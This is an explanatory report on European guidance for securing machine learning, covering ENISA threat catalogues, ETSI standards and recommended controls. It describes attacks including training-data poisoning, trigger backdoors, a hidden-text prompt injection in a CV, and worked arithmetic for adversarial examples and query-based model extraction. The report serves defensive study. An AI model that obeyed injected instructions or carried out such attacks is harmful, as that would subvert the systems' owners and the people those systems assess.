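# How European agencies and standards bodies have approached the security of machine learning

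## Who in Europe writes guidance on securing machine learning, and what force does it have?

Machine learning is a way of building software by fitting a mathematical model to examples instead of writing out rules by hand. Securing it means protecting these models from people who try to make them give wrong answers, to copy them, or to get private information out of them. In Europe, much of the public guidance comes from two bodies. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published a survey of threats to AI in 2020, and members of ETSI, a standards organisation, have written reports on attacks and defences since that year. In December 2025 ETSI published EN 304 223, a European Standard with baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Separately, the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law, requires AI in sensitive uses to be robust and secure against cyberattacks. Most of these texts do not bind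 companies on their own.

### What an attacker can do to a trained model

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules, and an attacker looks for a mistake in them, such as a web form that accepts a database command. Once somebody finds the mistake, the programmer can correct a few lines and ship a patch. A trained model's behaviour comes instead from thousands or billions of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusted until the outputs fitted the examples. It is very hard to tell from the weights what the model will do with a new input. An attacker can do damage without breaking into anything, by supplying some of the training examples, crafting an input, or asking questions and collecting the answers. Correcting a weakness often means training the model again, and even that may not remove it.

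AI systems remain exposed to older kinds of attack because they "never function standalone", as the European Commission notes in *ENISA publications on AI and cybersecurity*, but run inside larger computer systems. Someone who steals an administrator's password, for example, can copy a model file without knowing any machine learning.

ETSI's report on defences (2021) sorts attacks by whether they happen during training or once the model is in use. Data poisoning, which happens during training, means tampering with the training data or its labels to change how the trained model behaves. For example, spammers who mark thousands of their own messages as legitimate can cause the next version of a mail filter to let such messages through. A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A face-recognition lock might work correctly for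 every employee but also open for any stranger wearing a particular pair of yellow glasses. Poisoned data is a common way to plant a backdoor, but a supplier who delivers a finished model can also build one directly into the weights. Ordinary testing will probably miss a backdoor because the test inputs do not contain the trigger.

In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a model already in use so that the model gives a wrong output. The changed input is called an adversarial example. A few stickers on a stop sign can lead a car's vision system to classify it as a speed-limit sign. Model extraction is copying a model by querying it, as when a competitor sends a credit-scoring service a hundred thousand invented applications and trains its own model on the resulting scores. ETSI calls this "model stealing", and ENISA classes it as an "oracle" attack. Membership inference is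 working out from a model's outputs whether a given record was in its training data. If a clinic trained a model only on its HIV patients, and the model is unusually confident about one man's record, an outsider can infer that he was one of those patients.

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text is in a document or web page that the model reads. For example, a job applicant might use white type on a white page to hide an instruction to rank their CV first. The standard EN 304 223 treats data poisoning and indirect prompt injection as risks that traditional software does not have, according to arc42's short summary, *ETSI EN 304 223*.

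### A small example of evasion

The arithmetic behind evasion is simple enough to do by hand. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value *x* of an image by a weight *w*, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and assigns the image to one class if the total is above zero and to the other if it is below:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

Take an image of 10,000 pixels, with values from 0 for black to 1 for white, and suppose that the weights have an average absolute size of 0.01. The attacker knows the weights and may change each pixel by 0.03. That is about eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file, and hard to notice. The worst direction is easy to find: raise the pixel wherever the weight is positive and lower it wherever the weight is negative. Every pixel then pushes the score upward by 0.03 times the size of its weight. Leaving aside pixels already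 at 0 or 1, the total shift is

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.03 = 3

An image that started with a score of −1 ends at +2. If the model converts scores into probabilities with the usual logistic function, the probability of the wrong class rises from 27% to 88%.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pixel moves up or down by 0.03, and every weight has a size of exactly 0.01. The changes mostly cancel, so the typical shift is 0.03 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.03, a hundred times smaller than the deliberate shift. A model can therefore pass every test on noisy images and still fail against an attacker. The gap is wider for larger images, because the deliberate shift grows with the number of pixels and the random shift only with its square root.

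Modern neural networks are not linear, but many are close enough to linear over small changes for the same method to work. An attacker without the weights can still find which changes raise the score by querying the model repeatedly, and an adversarial example built on an extracted copy of the model often works on the original too.

### The bodies

ENISA was founded in 2004. Its present mandate comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Cybersecurity Act* (2019), under which it serves as "a reference point for advice and expertise on cybersecurity". The act describes its work in mild terms (assist, advise, support, promote). ENISA publishes guidelines and good practices, follows developments in standardisation and prepares candidate schemes for certifying products, but it cannot order a company to change a model. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a replacement, *The Cybersecurity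 Act 2* (European Commission, 2026), which would revise the agency's mandate. The proposal is still in Parliament. *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework* (Tar and Newman, 2026) reported a provisional timetable with a plenary vote in March 2027.

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, also advises, and is closer to the people who write the laws. When ENISA set up a 15-member expert group on AI cybersecurity, the JRC and ETSI were among its seven observers.

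CEN, CENELEC and ETSI are the three organisations that can adopt European Standards. CEN covers most industries, and CENELEC covers electrical engineering. Both work through national representation, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), so a German company, for example, takes its position to the German standards body, which sends delegates. CEN and CENELEC's joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is tasked with producing standards "to underpin primarily EU legislation, policies, principles, and values", according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site.

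The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) lets companies, universities and government departments join directly and send their own people. Members need not be European, and in 2019 ETSI had more than 850 member organisations from 65 countries. In January 2020, days before the United Kingdom left the EU, ETSI (2020) announced that its new group on AI security had chosen a chair from the British telecoms company BT and vice-chairs from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the Chinese manufacturer Huawei.

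National cybersecurity agencies also publish guidance. The best known are Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI, not to be confused with the British Standards Institution) and France's ANSSI. Both have legal powers over parts of their own country's administration and infrastructure, but their guidance on machine learning is mostly advice, and a company elsewhere in the EU has no duty to follow it.

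### From agency report to law

These bodies' documents can look much alike, with a list of threats followed by a list of measures, so it is easy to cite an advisory report as if it were a rule. Agency reports have the least force, and a company may follow or ignore their advice. ENISA (2026) states in the legal notice of its latest annual threat report that the publication is "for information purposes only".

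An ETSI Group Report has little more force. It contains only informative elements, according to ETSI's *Understanding standards*, so it sets no requirements for a company to meet. The industry group that writes the report also approves it, and four ETSI members are enough to request such a group. A Technical Report, which comes from a technical committee and contains explanatory material, sets no requirements either.

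An ETSI Technical Specification contains requirements. ETSI uses this form when a document must be available quickly, and the technical committee that drafted the document approves it. A company has to meet the requirements only if it claims to conform or if a customer writes them into a contract.

A European Standard needs consent from outside the committee. Under the rules that ETSI (2026) brought into force in September, when ETSI's members start a standard on their own initiative, national standards bodies hold a public enquiry on the draft and then vote. Votes are weighted by country, and adoption takes at least 71% of the votes cast. Unlike the documents below it, a European Standard imposes duties on the national bodies. By default, they must announce the standard within three months of publication and, within another six months, make it a national standard and withdraw any national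 standard that conflicts with it. Companies remain free to disregard it, because the European Parliament and Council's 2012 regulation defines a standard as a specification "with which compliance is not compulsory".

That definition also covers harmonised standards, but these have legal effect. A harmonised standard is a European Standard that the Commission requested to support a particular EU law. The Commission and the standards body compare the finished text with the request, and if the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that meets the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities start by assuming it meets the legal duties the standard covers. A company may choose another route, but few will prefer to, because they would then have to show by their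 own means that they comply.

Under a 2022 amendment to EU rules, only representatives of the national standards bodies may decide whether to accept a Commission request for a standard and whether to adopt the standard that results. A company such as Huawei can help to draft a requested standard at ETSI but cannot vote on its adoption.

Only the law binds companies directly. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to make those systems robust and cybersecure. This duty binds providers from the date it applies, whether or not a harmonised standard exists to explain it.

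### ETSI's group on Securing AI

ETSI announced its Industry Specification Group on Securing Artificial Intelligence on 1 October 2019 and called the first meeting for 23 October. The founding members included BT, Huawei, the NCSC, the Spanish operator Telefónica and a small consultancy, Cadzow Communications. ETSI (2019) said it set up the group because there was "no common understanding of what constitutes an attack on AI". The group's first tasks were to agree on a vocabulary of threats, write a problem statement and report on where training data comes from. It finished the problem statement first, and this became its first Group Report (Electronic Specifier, *Report paves the way for first world standards in securing AI*).

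An industry group suited that early stage because a few members could start one and publish without a national vote. But ETSI does not let industry groups work on anything the Commission has formally requested, so this one could not have written a harmonised standard for the AI Act. On 17 October 2023, ETSI (2023) announced that the group would become a full technical committee, TC SAI, citing that rule. On 7 December, ETSI (2023) reported that the committee had held its first meeting on 4 December, elected Scott Cadzow as chair and adopted 11 work items. (Cadzow's 2025 slides date the meeting to 3 and 4 December, but the 3rd was a Sunday.) Early in 2024, ETSI (2024) listed JTC 21, ENISA and the JRC among the bodies the committee had written to proposing collaboration.

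The conversion has not so far given ETSI the role it intended. Cadzow (2025) told a Polish workshop, in *AI Security Standards*, that "ETSI has not been invited to address the AI Act Standardisation Request". The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC to do that work. So although EN 304 223 is a full European Standard, which national bodies must adopt, meeting it creates no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

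### The main documents

The new committee reissued several of the old group's reports under new numbers, so the same work can turn up under two names. The Group Report on defences, GR SAI 005, became Technical Report TR 104 222, and the problem statement, GR SAI 004, became TR 104 221. The documents that matter most for what follows are these:

- December 2020: ENISA, *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (agency report)
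- December 2020: ETSI GR SAI 004, *Problem Statement* (Group Report)
- Spring 2021: ETSI GR SAI 005, *Mitigation Strategy Report* (Group Report)
- December 2021: ENISA, *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (agency report)
- March 2023: ENISA, *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation* (agency report)
- June 2023: ENISA, *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (agency report)
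- June 2024: the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 (law)
- April 2025: ETSI TS 104 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (Technical Specification)
- December 2025: ETSI EN 304 223, under the same title (European Standard), which ETSI announced on 14 January 2026, according to ETSI's *TC SAI* page

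## What did ENISA think could go wrong with an AI system?

ENISA's *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020) catalogues things that could go wrong with an AI system, from doctored training images to earthquakes. On publication, ENISA described it as a baseline for policymakers, standards bodies and engineers assessing the risks of a particular system. It also promised to follow up in 2021 with controls, which are technical or organisational measures that reduce a security risk. ETSI used the catalogue in its 2021 report on defences, which covers ways to counter the threats ENISA had identified, according to The Fast Mode's *ETSI Releases Report on Securing AI Based Systems*.

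ENISA begins by distinguishing three ways in which AI and security are related. People can attack AI systems, for instance by poisoning their training data. Defenders can use AI, as in a firewall that learns to recognise hostile traffic. Criminals can also use AI, for instance to run fake social media accounts or guess passwords. ENISA concentrates on the security of AI systems, reasoning that nobody can rely on an AI-based firewall until the AI inside it is secure. The first and third categories overlap somewhat, because ENISA also counts attempts to subvert existing AI systems as a malicious use of AI.

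Within AI, the catalogue deals mainly with machine learning. It leaves out ethics, and it is not about any one industry.

### How ENISA arrived at its list

ENISA used threat modelling, a routine practice in software security. A team works out what it has to protect and how each part could fail before it chooses any defences. ENISA's version has five steps:

1. Objectives: decide which security properties the system should have, for example that outsiders cannot read patient records.
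2. Survey: map the system's components, how they interact and which outside systems they depend on.
3. Assets: pick out the parts that need protection.
4. Threats: work out how each asset could fail in a way that defeats the objectives.
5. Vulnerabilities: determine, usually from known attacks, whether the system is open to those threats.

ENISA left most of the vulnerability step to later work, explaining in a footnote that this step requires a specific use case. The omission is large because under ISO 27005, the risk-management standard that ENISA follows, a risk arises when a threat exploits a vulnerability of an asset and harms the organisation. A hospital can learn from the catalogue that somebody might poison the training data of its X-ray classifier, but to know whether it has a risk, it must still find out whether an outsider can add an image to that data.

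For the survey step, ENISA drew up a generic lifecycle of 12 phases. A company defines its business goal, collects data, explores it and pre-processes it, which includes cleaning and labelling. It then selects features, chooses a model, trains it and tunes it. It may also start from another organisation's trained model, which is known as transfer learning. Then it deploys the model, maintains it and assesses its effect on the business. ENISA concedes that some phases overlap, tuning and training in particular. Separating them is still useful because different people have access in each phase. A labelling contractor may never see the finished model, for example, and customers who query it may never see the training data.

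ENISA lists about 70 assets in six categories: data, models, actors, processes, environment and tools, and artefacts. The environment and tools category includes processors and software libraries, while artefacts include access lists, model architectures and data governance policies. Actors are people and companies, such as data scientists and cloud providers. They count as assets because the system depends on them, although ENISA also lists insiders among the possible attackers.

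ENISA then identified 74 threats to the assets and grouped them into eight categories from its general taxonomy of cyber threats. Some threats belong in more than one category, so the descriptions run to 96 entries. Wrong labels, for example, can come from a saboteur or from a careless annotator.

| Category | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nefarious activity and abuse | 39 | Data poisoning |
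| Unintentional damage | 19 | Training data that do not represent the population |
| Failures or malfunctions | 15 | Missing documentation |
| Legal | 9 | A supplier that breaks data protection rules |
| Eavesdropping, interception and hijacking | 5 | Theft of data in transit |
| Physical attacks | 5 | Tampering with a communication network |
| Outages | 2 | Loss of a network connection |
| Disasters | 2 | Flood or earthquake |

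About half of the entries are in categories that need no attacker at all.

### The surveillance camera

In one of ENISA's few worked examples, a company is training an image classifier for a surveillance camera. An attacker slips an image with a certain pixel pattern and the label "policeman" into the training data. After the company connects the trained classifier to the camera, the attacker walks past holding a gun and wearing a T-shirt with the same pattern. No alarm sounds, presumably because police officers are expected to carry guns.

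In ENISA's scheme, the affected asset is training data, which ENISA assigns to the model selection, model training and transfer learning phases. ENISA classifies the threat, a backdoor, as nefarious activity and the impact as a loss of integrity.

The asset label identifies who has to act, in this case whoever looks after the training data, and the phase label shows when. Once training is over, the attacker only has to wear a T-shirt, and a firewall around the camera will not prevent the attack.

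The same walk past the camera could also be an evasion attack. The attacker could study the finished classifier and compute a pattern that it misclassifies as a police uniform, without touching the training data. A guard watching the screen could not tell the two attacks apart, but the distinction matters a lot to the company because careful checks on the training data would stop the backdoor but not evasion. ENISA reflects this difference in a separate entry for adversarial examples, which places the attack in the phase when the model is in use and lists both the model and the data as affected assets.

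ENISA doesn't indicate how hard the attack in its example would be. It mentions a single doctored image, and one image among a million would probably not affect what the classifier learns. It also doesn't explain how the attacker got write access to the data. Both questions belong to the vulnerability step.

### Deriving robustness from integrity

Security specialists traditionally judge a system by three properties: confidentiality (only authorised people can read the information), integrity (nobody has improperly altered it) and availability (the system works when people need it). ENISA recorded which of these each threat affects, then used the results to derive each threat's effect on ten further properties. Three of the ten, authenticity, authorisation and non-repudiation (people cannot later deny what they did), are also traditional. The other seven, adapted from a checklist by a Commission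 expert group, are more specific to AI: robustness, trustworthiness, safety, transparency, explainability, accountability and data protection.

ENISA's derivation uses short rules. A loss of integrity may reduce accountability, because it becomes harder to verify who did what. A loss of integrity or availability may reduce safety. For robustness, ENISA writes "availability and integrity", but it must mean that the loss of either is enough. Otherwise the backdoor in the camera, which affects only integrity, would not affect the classifier's robustness.

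The rules let companies handle AI without learning a new framework, because they already have staff, procedures and insurance policies organised around confidentiality, integrity and availability. The rules also connect technical failures to harm. ENISA treats biased input data, for example, as a breach of integrity that can lead a system to misclassify people and shut them out of services.

But the rules do little to distinguish one threat from another. All ten derived properties depend at least partly on integrity, and 32 of the 39 entries under nefarious activity affect integrity. Under the rules, most of these attacks could therefore affect all ten properties.

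It also leaves out quantity. Take the linear classifier from the earlier example, with 10,000 pixels and weights of average size 0.01. If an attacker may change each pixel by at most *ε*, the largest possible shift in the score is

10,000 × 0.01 × *ε* = 100*ε*

An image with a score of −1 therefore keeps its class as long as *ε* is below 0.01, which is two or three of the 255 brightness steps. Whether this classifier is robust depends on the *ε* that somebody chooses. A usable requirement would have to fix that number, the kinds of change it applies to, and the share of images that must survive. For example, it might demand that for 95% of test images *x*, the model *f* satisfies

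*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *f*(*x*) for every change *δ* with |*δᵢ*| ≤ 0.01 at each pixel *i*

A requirement that a model's answer stay the same under small changes to an image should also require the original answer to be correct, since a model that labels every image "cat" would otherwise pass. ENISA's scheme doesn't record how large a change a model can withstand. It gives the same entry, "integrity", to a model that fails after a change of one brightness step and to one that fails only when the image is visibly ruined.

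Integrity also needs a broader meaning to cover evasion. A sticker on a road sign can make a model give the wrong answer even though the camera transmits the scene accurately, the model runs as its maker built it, and nobody has tampered with any file.

### One entry among many

ENISA calls attacks on models in use "one of the most prominent and highly publicized threats", but its entry on adversarial examples is shorter than the preceding entry, on access lists. The access-list entry describes a group of sensors with permission to update a dataset. When an administrator adds this group to several others, it becomes hard to trace who has inherited which permissions, and an untrusted source may end up able to write to the data. The list also includes power cuts, insiders who leak models out of revenge, and dependence on a single supplier, which ENISA admits is not necessarily a cybersecurity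 threat.

ENISA's broad coverage is useful because research on machine-learning security has concentrated on clever attacks against models. A company that reads only this research could harden its classifier but leave its training data in an unprotected cloud folder, and an attacker will usually take the easier route. Engineers who work through ENISA's assets one by one are more likely to notice that the folder is unprotected.

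The list is harder to use for someone who wants to understand a particular attack. Adversarial examples have a main entry, but three other entries cover misclassification, the transfer of adversarial examples from one model to another, and attackers who know the model's inner workings. Each of the four lists a different set of affected assets, and together they cover every category except artefacts. Membership inference appears under "elevation of privilege", where few people would look for it. The entry on data poisoning lists processes, tools and models as affected assets, but not data.

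ENISA did not rank these threats by likelihood, nor did it rank the possible attackers, who range from states and terrorists to business competitors and teenagers with ready-made scripts. Its reason was that likelihood depends on how a system is used, and it expected later studies of individual sectors to assess likelihood and impact. That is reasonable up to a point, since a border-control system attracts different attackers from a music app. But ENISA's own definition of threat modelling ends with prioritising the threats, and a small firm that can afford only three controls will get little help in choosing them from 96 unranked entries.

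Mauri and Damiani (2022) later tried to fill the gap with *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, which proposes a method for assessing the security of a machine-learning system. The method also starts from the assets, and it borrows from engineering the practice of listing the ways each part can fail and the effects of each failure. Damiani had been a member of ENISA's working group.

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, went further and built a tool that ranks attacks by risk. The owner of a system picks a possible attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and fills in a questionnaire. The questions cover, for example, how easily this attacker could manipulate the inputs and how much harm a wrong output or a leak would do. The tool turns the answers into values between 0 and 1, looks up how often each attack succeeded under similar conditions in published research,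 and computes a risk score for each attack. Shapira and colleagues tried it on six applications, including an email security system, and found that the results agreed closely with experts' analysis. Because the success rates come from research papers, a high score means that an attack would probably work if somebody tried it, but it doesn't measure how likely anybody is to try.

### Applying the approach to automated driving

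ENISA had called for a closer look at health, cars and finance, and cars came first. In February 2021 a joint team from ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre published a study of vehicles that drive themselves, either everywhere or under certain conditions such as on particular roads. Dede, Hamon and colleagues, in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving*, mapped the car's functions to the sensors and AI techniques behind them. They then wrote five hypothetical attack scenarios and gave each a set of ratings:

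| Scenario | Impact | Ease of detection | Spread to other cars | Recovery time and effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered road signs or lane markings | Medium to high | Easy to hard | Low | Medium |
| Tampering with the planning software's inputs from inside the car's network | High | Difficult | High | High |
| Poisoned data about stop signs | High | Easy to difficult | Medium | High |
| A malicious software update from the manufacturer's server | High to crucial | Medium | High | Medium to high |
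| Jammed sensors or false satellite positions | High to crucial | Medium | High | Medium to high |

In the poisoning scenario, an attacker puts up signs that look like stop signs but have the word "SHOP" on them. Passing cars stop to be safe and report an anomaly to the manufacturer. An employee there sees that the sign is not a real stop sign and correctly labels it "do not stop". Without breaking into any system, the attacker repeats this with different cars until the correction is likely to enter the next update. After the update, a sticker that turns the T of a real stop sign into an H may be enough to make cars drive through the junction without stopping.

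These scenarios clearly improve on the 2020 catalogue. They follow each attack from beginning to end, which shows where a defender might interrupt it. The ratings also roughly rank the attacks by seriousness, although they again leave out likelihood. An altered sign endangers only the cars that pass it, while the attacks that can reach a whole fleet go through radio signals, an internet-connected dashboard computer or the manufacturer's update server. Two of these attacks, the malicious update and the jamming, require no adversarial machine learning.

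The suggested countermeasures are uneven in a similar way. Dede and colleagues propose 16 measures against the malicious update, nearly all of them standard practice in computer security, such as checking that software is authentic before installing it. They give much less advice about countering attacks on the model itself. "Hardening against adversarial examples" is a single line, and the study's own review of such hardening is discouraging. For instance, training a model on adversarial examples protects it against only a limited set of attacks and makes it less accurate.

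In a small experiment, the team also trained a traffic-sign detector on a public set of German road scenes and attacked it in two ways. In the first attack, the team assumed that an intruder had already got into the car's computer and could slightly change every pixel of the camera image. The detector then reported more than 100 signs in a scene that contained two. In the second, the team changed only a few pixels on a sign, as a sticker would, and the detector classified "keep right" as "priority road". The false signs make the detector useless, which is a loss of availability, while the misread sign is a loss of integrity, so one technique can damage either property. The experiment is modest evidence because the team illustrated each attack with one scene and gave no success rates, and the sticker existed only in the image file.

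Other groups had done more realistic tests. Dede and colleagues describe one in which researchers used black tape to lengthen the middle stroke of the 3 on a 35-mph sign, and a Tesla read it as 85. In another, researchers used a drone to project false traffic signs, and a commercial driver-assistance system classified them as real. Dede and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence so far comes from theory and controlled experiments.

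Paul Bischoff of the technology website Comparitech suggested that few people would bother with such attacks because there was no money in them, according to CPO Magazine's *EU Agency for Cybersecurity Says Autonomous Vehicles Highly Vulnerable*. The magazine answered that attackers could hold a car's passengers to ransom. ENISA's 2020 catalogue mentions terrorists, who might use a hacked car as a weapon and would not need a financial motive.

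The study's recommendations fall into five groups. Manufacturers should test the security of models and data throughout their life, because each update can introduce a new weakness. They should extend their security policy to suppliers, since a car may contain dozens of control units from several companies. AI security should become part of ordinary cybersecurity work. Companies should also prepare for incidents, train their staff, and put car engineers, machine-learning specialists and security experts on the same teams. Much of this would apply to any complicated product that contains software. The most useful advice is more specific, such as comparing the signs the camera reads with a digital map stored in the car, and keeping records that let investigators reconstruct how the car reached a decision before a crash.

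## Which controls did ENISA recommend, and how did it choose them?

In December 2021, a year after its catalogue of threats, ENISA published the controls it had promised. *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021) lists 37, from staff training to adding adversarial examples to the training data. It also covers vulnerabilities, which the catalogue had mostly left out, so a reader can see which weakness each control should fix.

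### From 200 documents to 37 controls

ENISA began with more than 200 documents on machine learning, about half of them on security. It used these and interviews with its expert group to draw up a taxonomy of 40 common algorithms (the annex lists 42). The taxonomy sorts them by the problem they address, such as computer vision, the type of data they use, and how they learn. In supervised learning, the training examples come with the right answers, such as photos labelled "cat" or "dog". In unsupervised learning, the algorithm looks for patterns in unlabelled data. In reinforcement learning, it learns by trial and error.

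ENISA also recorded whether people can understand an algorithm's decisions and whether the algorithm gives a probability with its answer. ENISA calls that probability "accuracy", which is misleading because a wrong answer can have a high probability. The linear classifier in the earlier example ended up assigning a probability of 88% to the wrong class.

The taxonomy is uneven. It lists Adam, a procedure for adjusting weights during training, alongside finished models, and it puts GPT-3 under supervised classification. ENISA wanted the taxonomy to link threats to controls, but concluded that all its controls apply to all algorithms and only the techniques for implementing them differ. A reader who wants to protect a particular system therefore loses little by skipping the taxonomy.

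For the threats, ENISA started from the 74 in its catalogue and ended with six, plus seven more specific sub-threats:

| Threat | Sub-threats |
|---|---|
| Evasion | Adversarial examples built with inside knowledge of the model |
| Oracle attacks, such as model extraction and membership inference | None |
| Poisoning | Changed labels |
| Disclosure of the model or data | Leaked data; leaked model |
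| Compromise of components, such as a software library | None |
| Failure or malfunction | Human error; inputs that overload the model; security incidents that staff fail to report |

ENISA looked for controls in the research literature and in two widely used collections of ordinary security measures, the international ISO 27001 and 27002 standards and the American NIST 800-53. It then reviewed the result with its expert group, which included academics, industry experts, and people from Europol and the European Defence Agency, according to ENISA's press release *Artificial Intelligence*.

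| Class | Controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational | 11 | Give each user only the access that their role requires |
| Technical | 10 | Check software components for known weaknesses |
| Specific to machine learning | 16 | Add adversarial examples to the training data |

ENISA classifies the controls loosely. It files the cleaning of poisoned training data under "technical", though this takes specialised machine-learning methods, and files staff awareness training under "specific to machine learning". The annex on implementation is a better guide to where the controls come from. ENISA refers the reader to the ISO and NIST documents for 21 of the 37 controls and to research papers for 14. The other two have neither an example nor a reference. One of them is to ensure that the model can cope with the conditions it will meet in use, which is close to what many people mean by robustness.

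ENISA could list a measure if it had been proposed in research or a standard, it addressed one of the vulnerabilities, and the experts did not object. ENISA did not test whether the measures worked.

### Tracing two attacks

ENISA's annexes link each threat to the vulnerabilities that allow it, each vulnerability to controls, and most controls to techniques that engineers can use.

Take evasion first, in the form of the T-shirt pattern that the surveillance camera's finished classifier mistakes for a police uniform. ENISA divides the life of a model into ten stages and places evasion only in the last, monitoring, when the model is in use. The chain continues as follows, with the last two rows applying to attackers who have inside knowledge of the model:

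| Vulnerability | Control | Examples of techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody detects abnormal inputs | Use tools that detect adversarial examples; include the system in incident response | A small extra network trained to spot adversarial examples |
| The design takes little account of evasion | Choose a more resilient design | Randomisation; defensive distillation |
| Staff do not consider attacks on machine learning | Make them aware of such attacks | Training sessions |
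| The model never saw attacks in training | Add adversarial examples to the training data | Adversarial training and four variants of it |
| Attackers can study a widely known model | Assess the model's exposure; use a model to which adversarial examples transfer less easily; keep security up to date | Regular audits |
| The attacker fully controls the inputs | Modify the inputs | Adding random noise; removing noise |
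| Too much information about the model is available | Reduce it | Rules on who may see which documents |
| The outputs reveal too much about the model | Make them less informative | Gradient masking |

If the attacker instead plants the "policeman" image in the training data, the threat is poisoning. ENISA places poisoning in eight of the ten stages, all except testing and evaluation, because data, labels and weights can all change hands along the way. The chain for poisoning has more links:

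| Vulnerability | Control | Examples of techniques |
|---|---|---|
| The model is easy to poison | Choose a more resilient design; assess the model's exposure; keep security up to date | Training several models on different samples of the data and combining their answers |
| There is too little data to dilute the poison | Enlarge the training data | Making altered copies of existing examples |
| Access rights or login checks are weak | Give users only the access they need; enforce login policies | Multi-factor authentication |
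| Data management is poor | Apply the organisation's data security rules | Protecting data in transit |
| Nobody has defined what normal behaviour looks like | Define indicators and monitor them | A dashboard |
| Staff do not consider attacks on machine learning | Make them aware of such attacks | Training sessions |
| Nobody checks the data coming in | Check all data the model uses | Having a person review the most important data |
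| Data, labels or models come from unsafe sources | Use reliable sources | Reviewing connections to outside systems |
| Nobody looks for poisoned examples | Clean the training data | Testing how each example affects the model |
| Nobody checks the finished model for poison | Test it after evaluation | STRIP, which disturbs inputs and watches the predictions |

For the camera, the access and source controls look the most promising, because an attacker who cannot write to the dataset cannot plant the image. Enlarging the dataset would probably not help, because extra images of people in ordinary clothes include no examples of the pattern with a label other than "policeman". ENISA notes that this control works better against poison meant to make a model generally worse than against backdoors.

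ENISA recommends running the STRIP test for backdoors before launch and at intervals afterwards. The tester lays other pictures over an image and checks whether the model's answer changes. If the image contains a backdoor's trigger, the answer tends to stay the same. Before launch, the test can catch the T-shirt pattern only if it appears in one of the tested images. Running it on the whole training set would include the poisoned image, but ENISA warns that the method can be very slow and may not be feasible for large datasets.

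A reader can trace any of the other threats in four steps:

1. Look up the threat's definition and the stages at which it can occur.
2. Find its vulnerabilities in the annex that maps controls to threats, and cross out those that the system does not have.
3. Read off the controls for the remaining vulnerabilities, and check at which stages each one applies.
4. Look up the techniques for each control in the annex on implementation.

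For oracle attacks, a reader who crosses nothing out should end up with seven controls, including differential privacy and less informative outputs. The annex is the better source for the second step, because the main text's table of vulnerabilities repeats one line about evasion and omits another. The annex also has an error in the row on widely known models, where it lists a vulnerability ("lack of security process…") instead of a control, presumably the one on keeping security up to date.

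### What the machine-learning controls do, and what they cost

Adding adversarial examples to the training data means training the model on images altered to mislead it, with the correct labels. ENISA assigns this control to the stages in which a team collects and prepares data. But the most damaging alteration to an image depends on the model's weights, which change during training, so a fixed batch prepared beforehand soon goes out of date. ENISA partly allows for this by suggesting that such training could be continuous.

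Input modification changes each input before the model sees it, for example by adding random noise, to disrupt the pattern the attacker calculated. ENISA cautions that the changes should not harm performance on honest inputs too much. The linear classifier from the earlier example shows why this constraint is serious. Random noise moved its score a hundred times less than an attack of the same size, so adding noise of that size as a defence would barely weaken the attack, and noise strong enough to counter it would ruin the image.

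Cleaning the training data means removing suspicious examples. One technique that ENISA names, RONI, trains the model with and without a given example and rejects the example if it makes the model less accurate. This can catch sabotage that lowers accuracy, but a good backdoor leaves accuracy on ordinary images unchanged, so the "policeman" image might pass.

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can influence the trained model. ENISA describes it as a strong mathematical definition but doesn't give the mathematics. In its strictest form, it requires that for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and for any set *S* of possible trained models,

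P(training on *D* gives a model in *S*) ≤ *e*^*ε* × P(training on *D′* gives a model in *S*)

With differential privacy at *ε* = 0.1, including a patient's record can make any outcome at most about 11% more likely, so an outsider can learn very little from the model about whether that patient was in the data. At *ε* = 5, the outcome can be up to about 148 times as likely, and the guarantee means little. To get a small *ε*, engineers have to add noise during training, which ENISA warns can greatly reduce the model's performance. ENISA recommends differential privacy "to a sufficient degree" but doesn't suggest a value of *ε*, so readers have to decide how much performance to give up for privacy.

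In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. For example, hospitals can each train on their own patients' scans and send only the resulting changes in the weights to a coordinator. ENISA recommends this to prevent data leaks, since no organisation has to give its records to a third party. However, it interferes with another control, because a coordinator who never sees the scans cannot remove poisoned ones.

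A model with less informative outputs might tell a loan applicant "refused" but not "refused, 73% probability". ENISA calls this basic hygiene and adds that attackers often need very little information anyway. For example, if the linear classifier returns exact probabilities, an attacker can send one black image and then 10,000 images with a single white pixel each, and calculate every weight from the answers. If it returns only the class, and every weight has a size of 0.01, the attacker can start with two images that get different answers, with scores 3 apart, and repeatedly blend them to find the point where the answer changes. Ten queries bring the score to within 3/2¹⁰, or about 0.003, of zero. Changing one pixel by 0.5 now moves the score by 0.005, and whether the class flips reveals whether that pixel's weight is positive or negative. After 10,000 such queries the attacker knows the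 sign of every weight, which is all that the attack in the earlier example required. With the probabilities hidden, the attacker needs only about ten extra queries. Real networks are harder to map, but limiting the number of queries may well protect a model better than hiding the probabilities.

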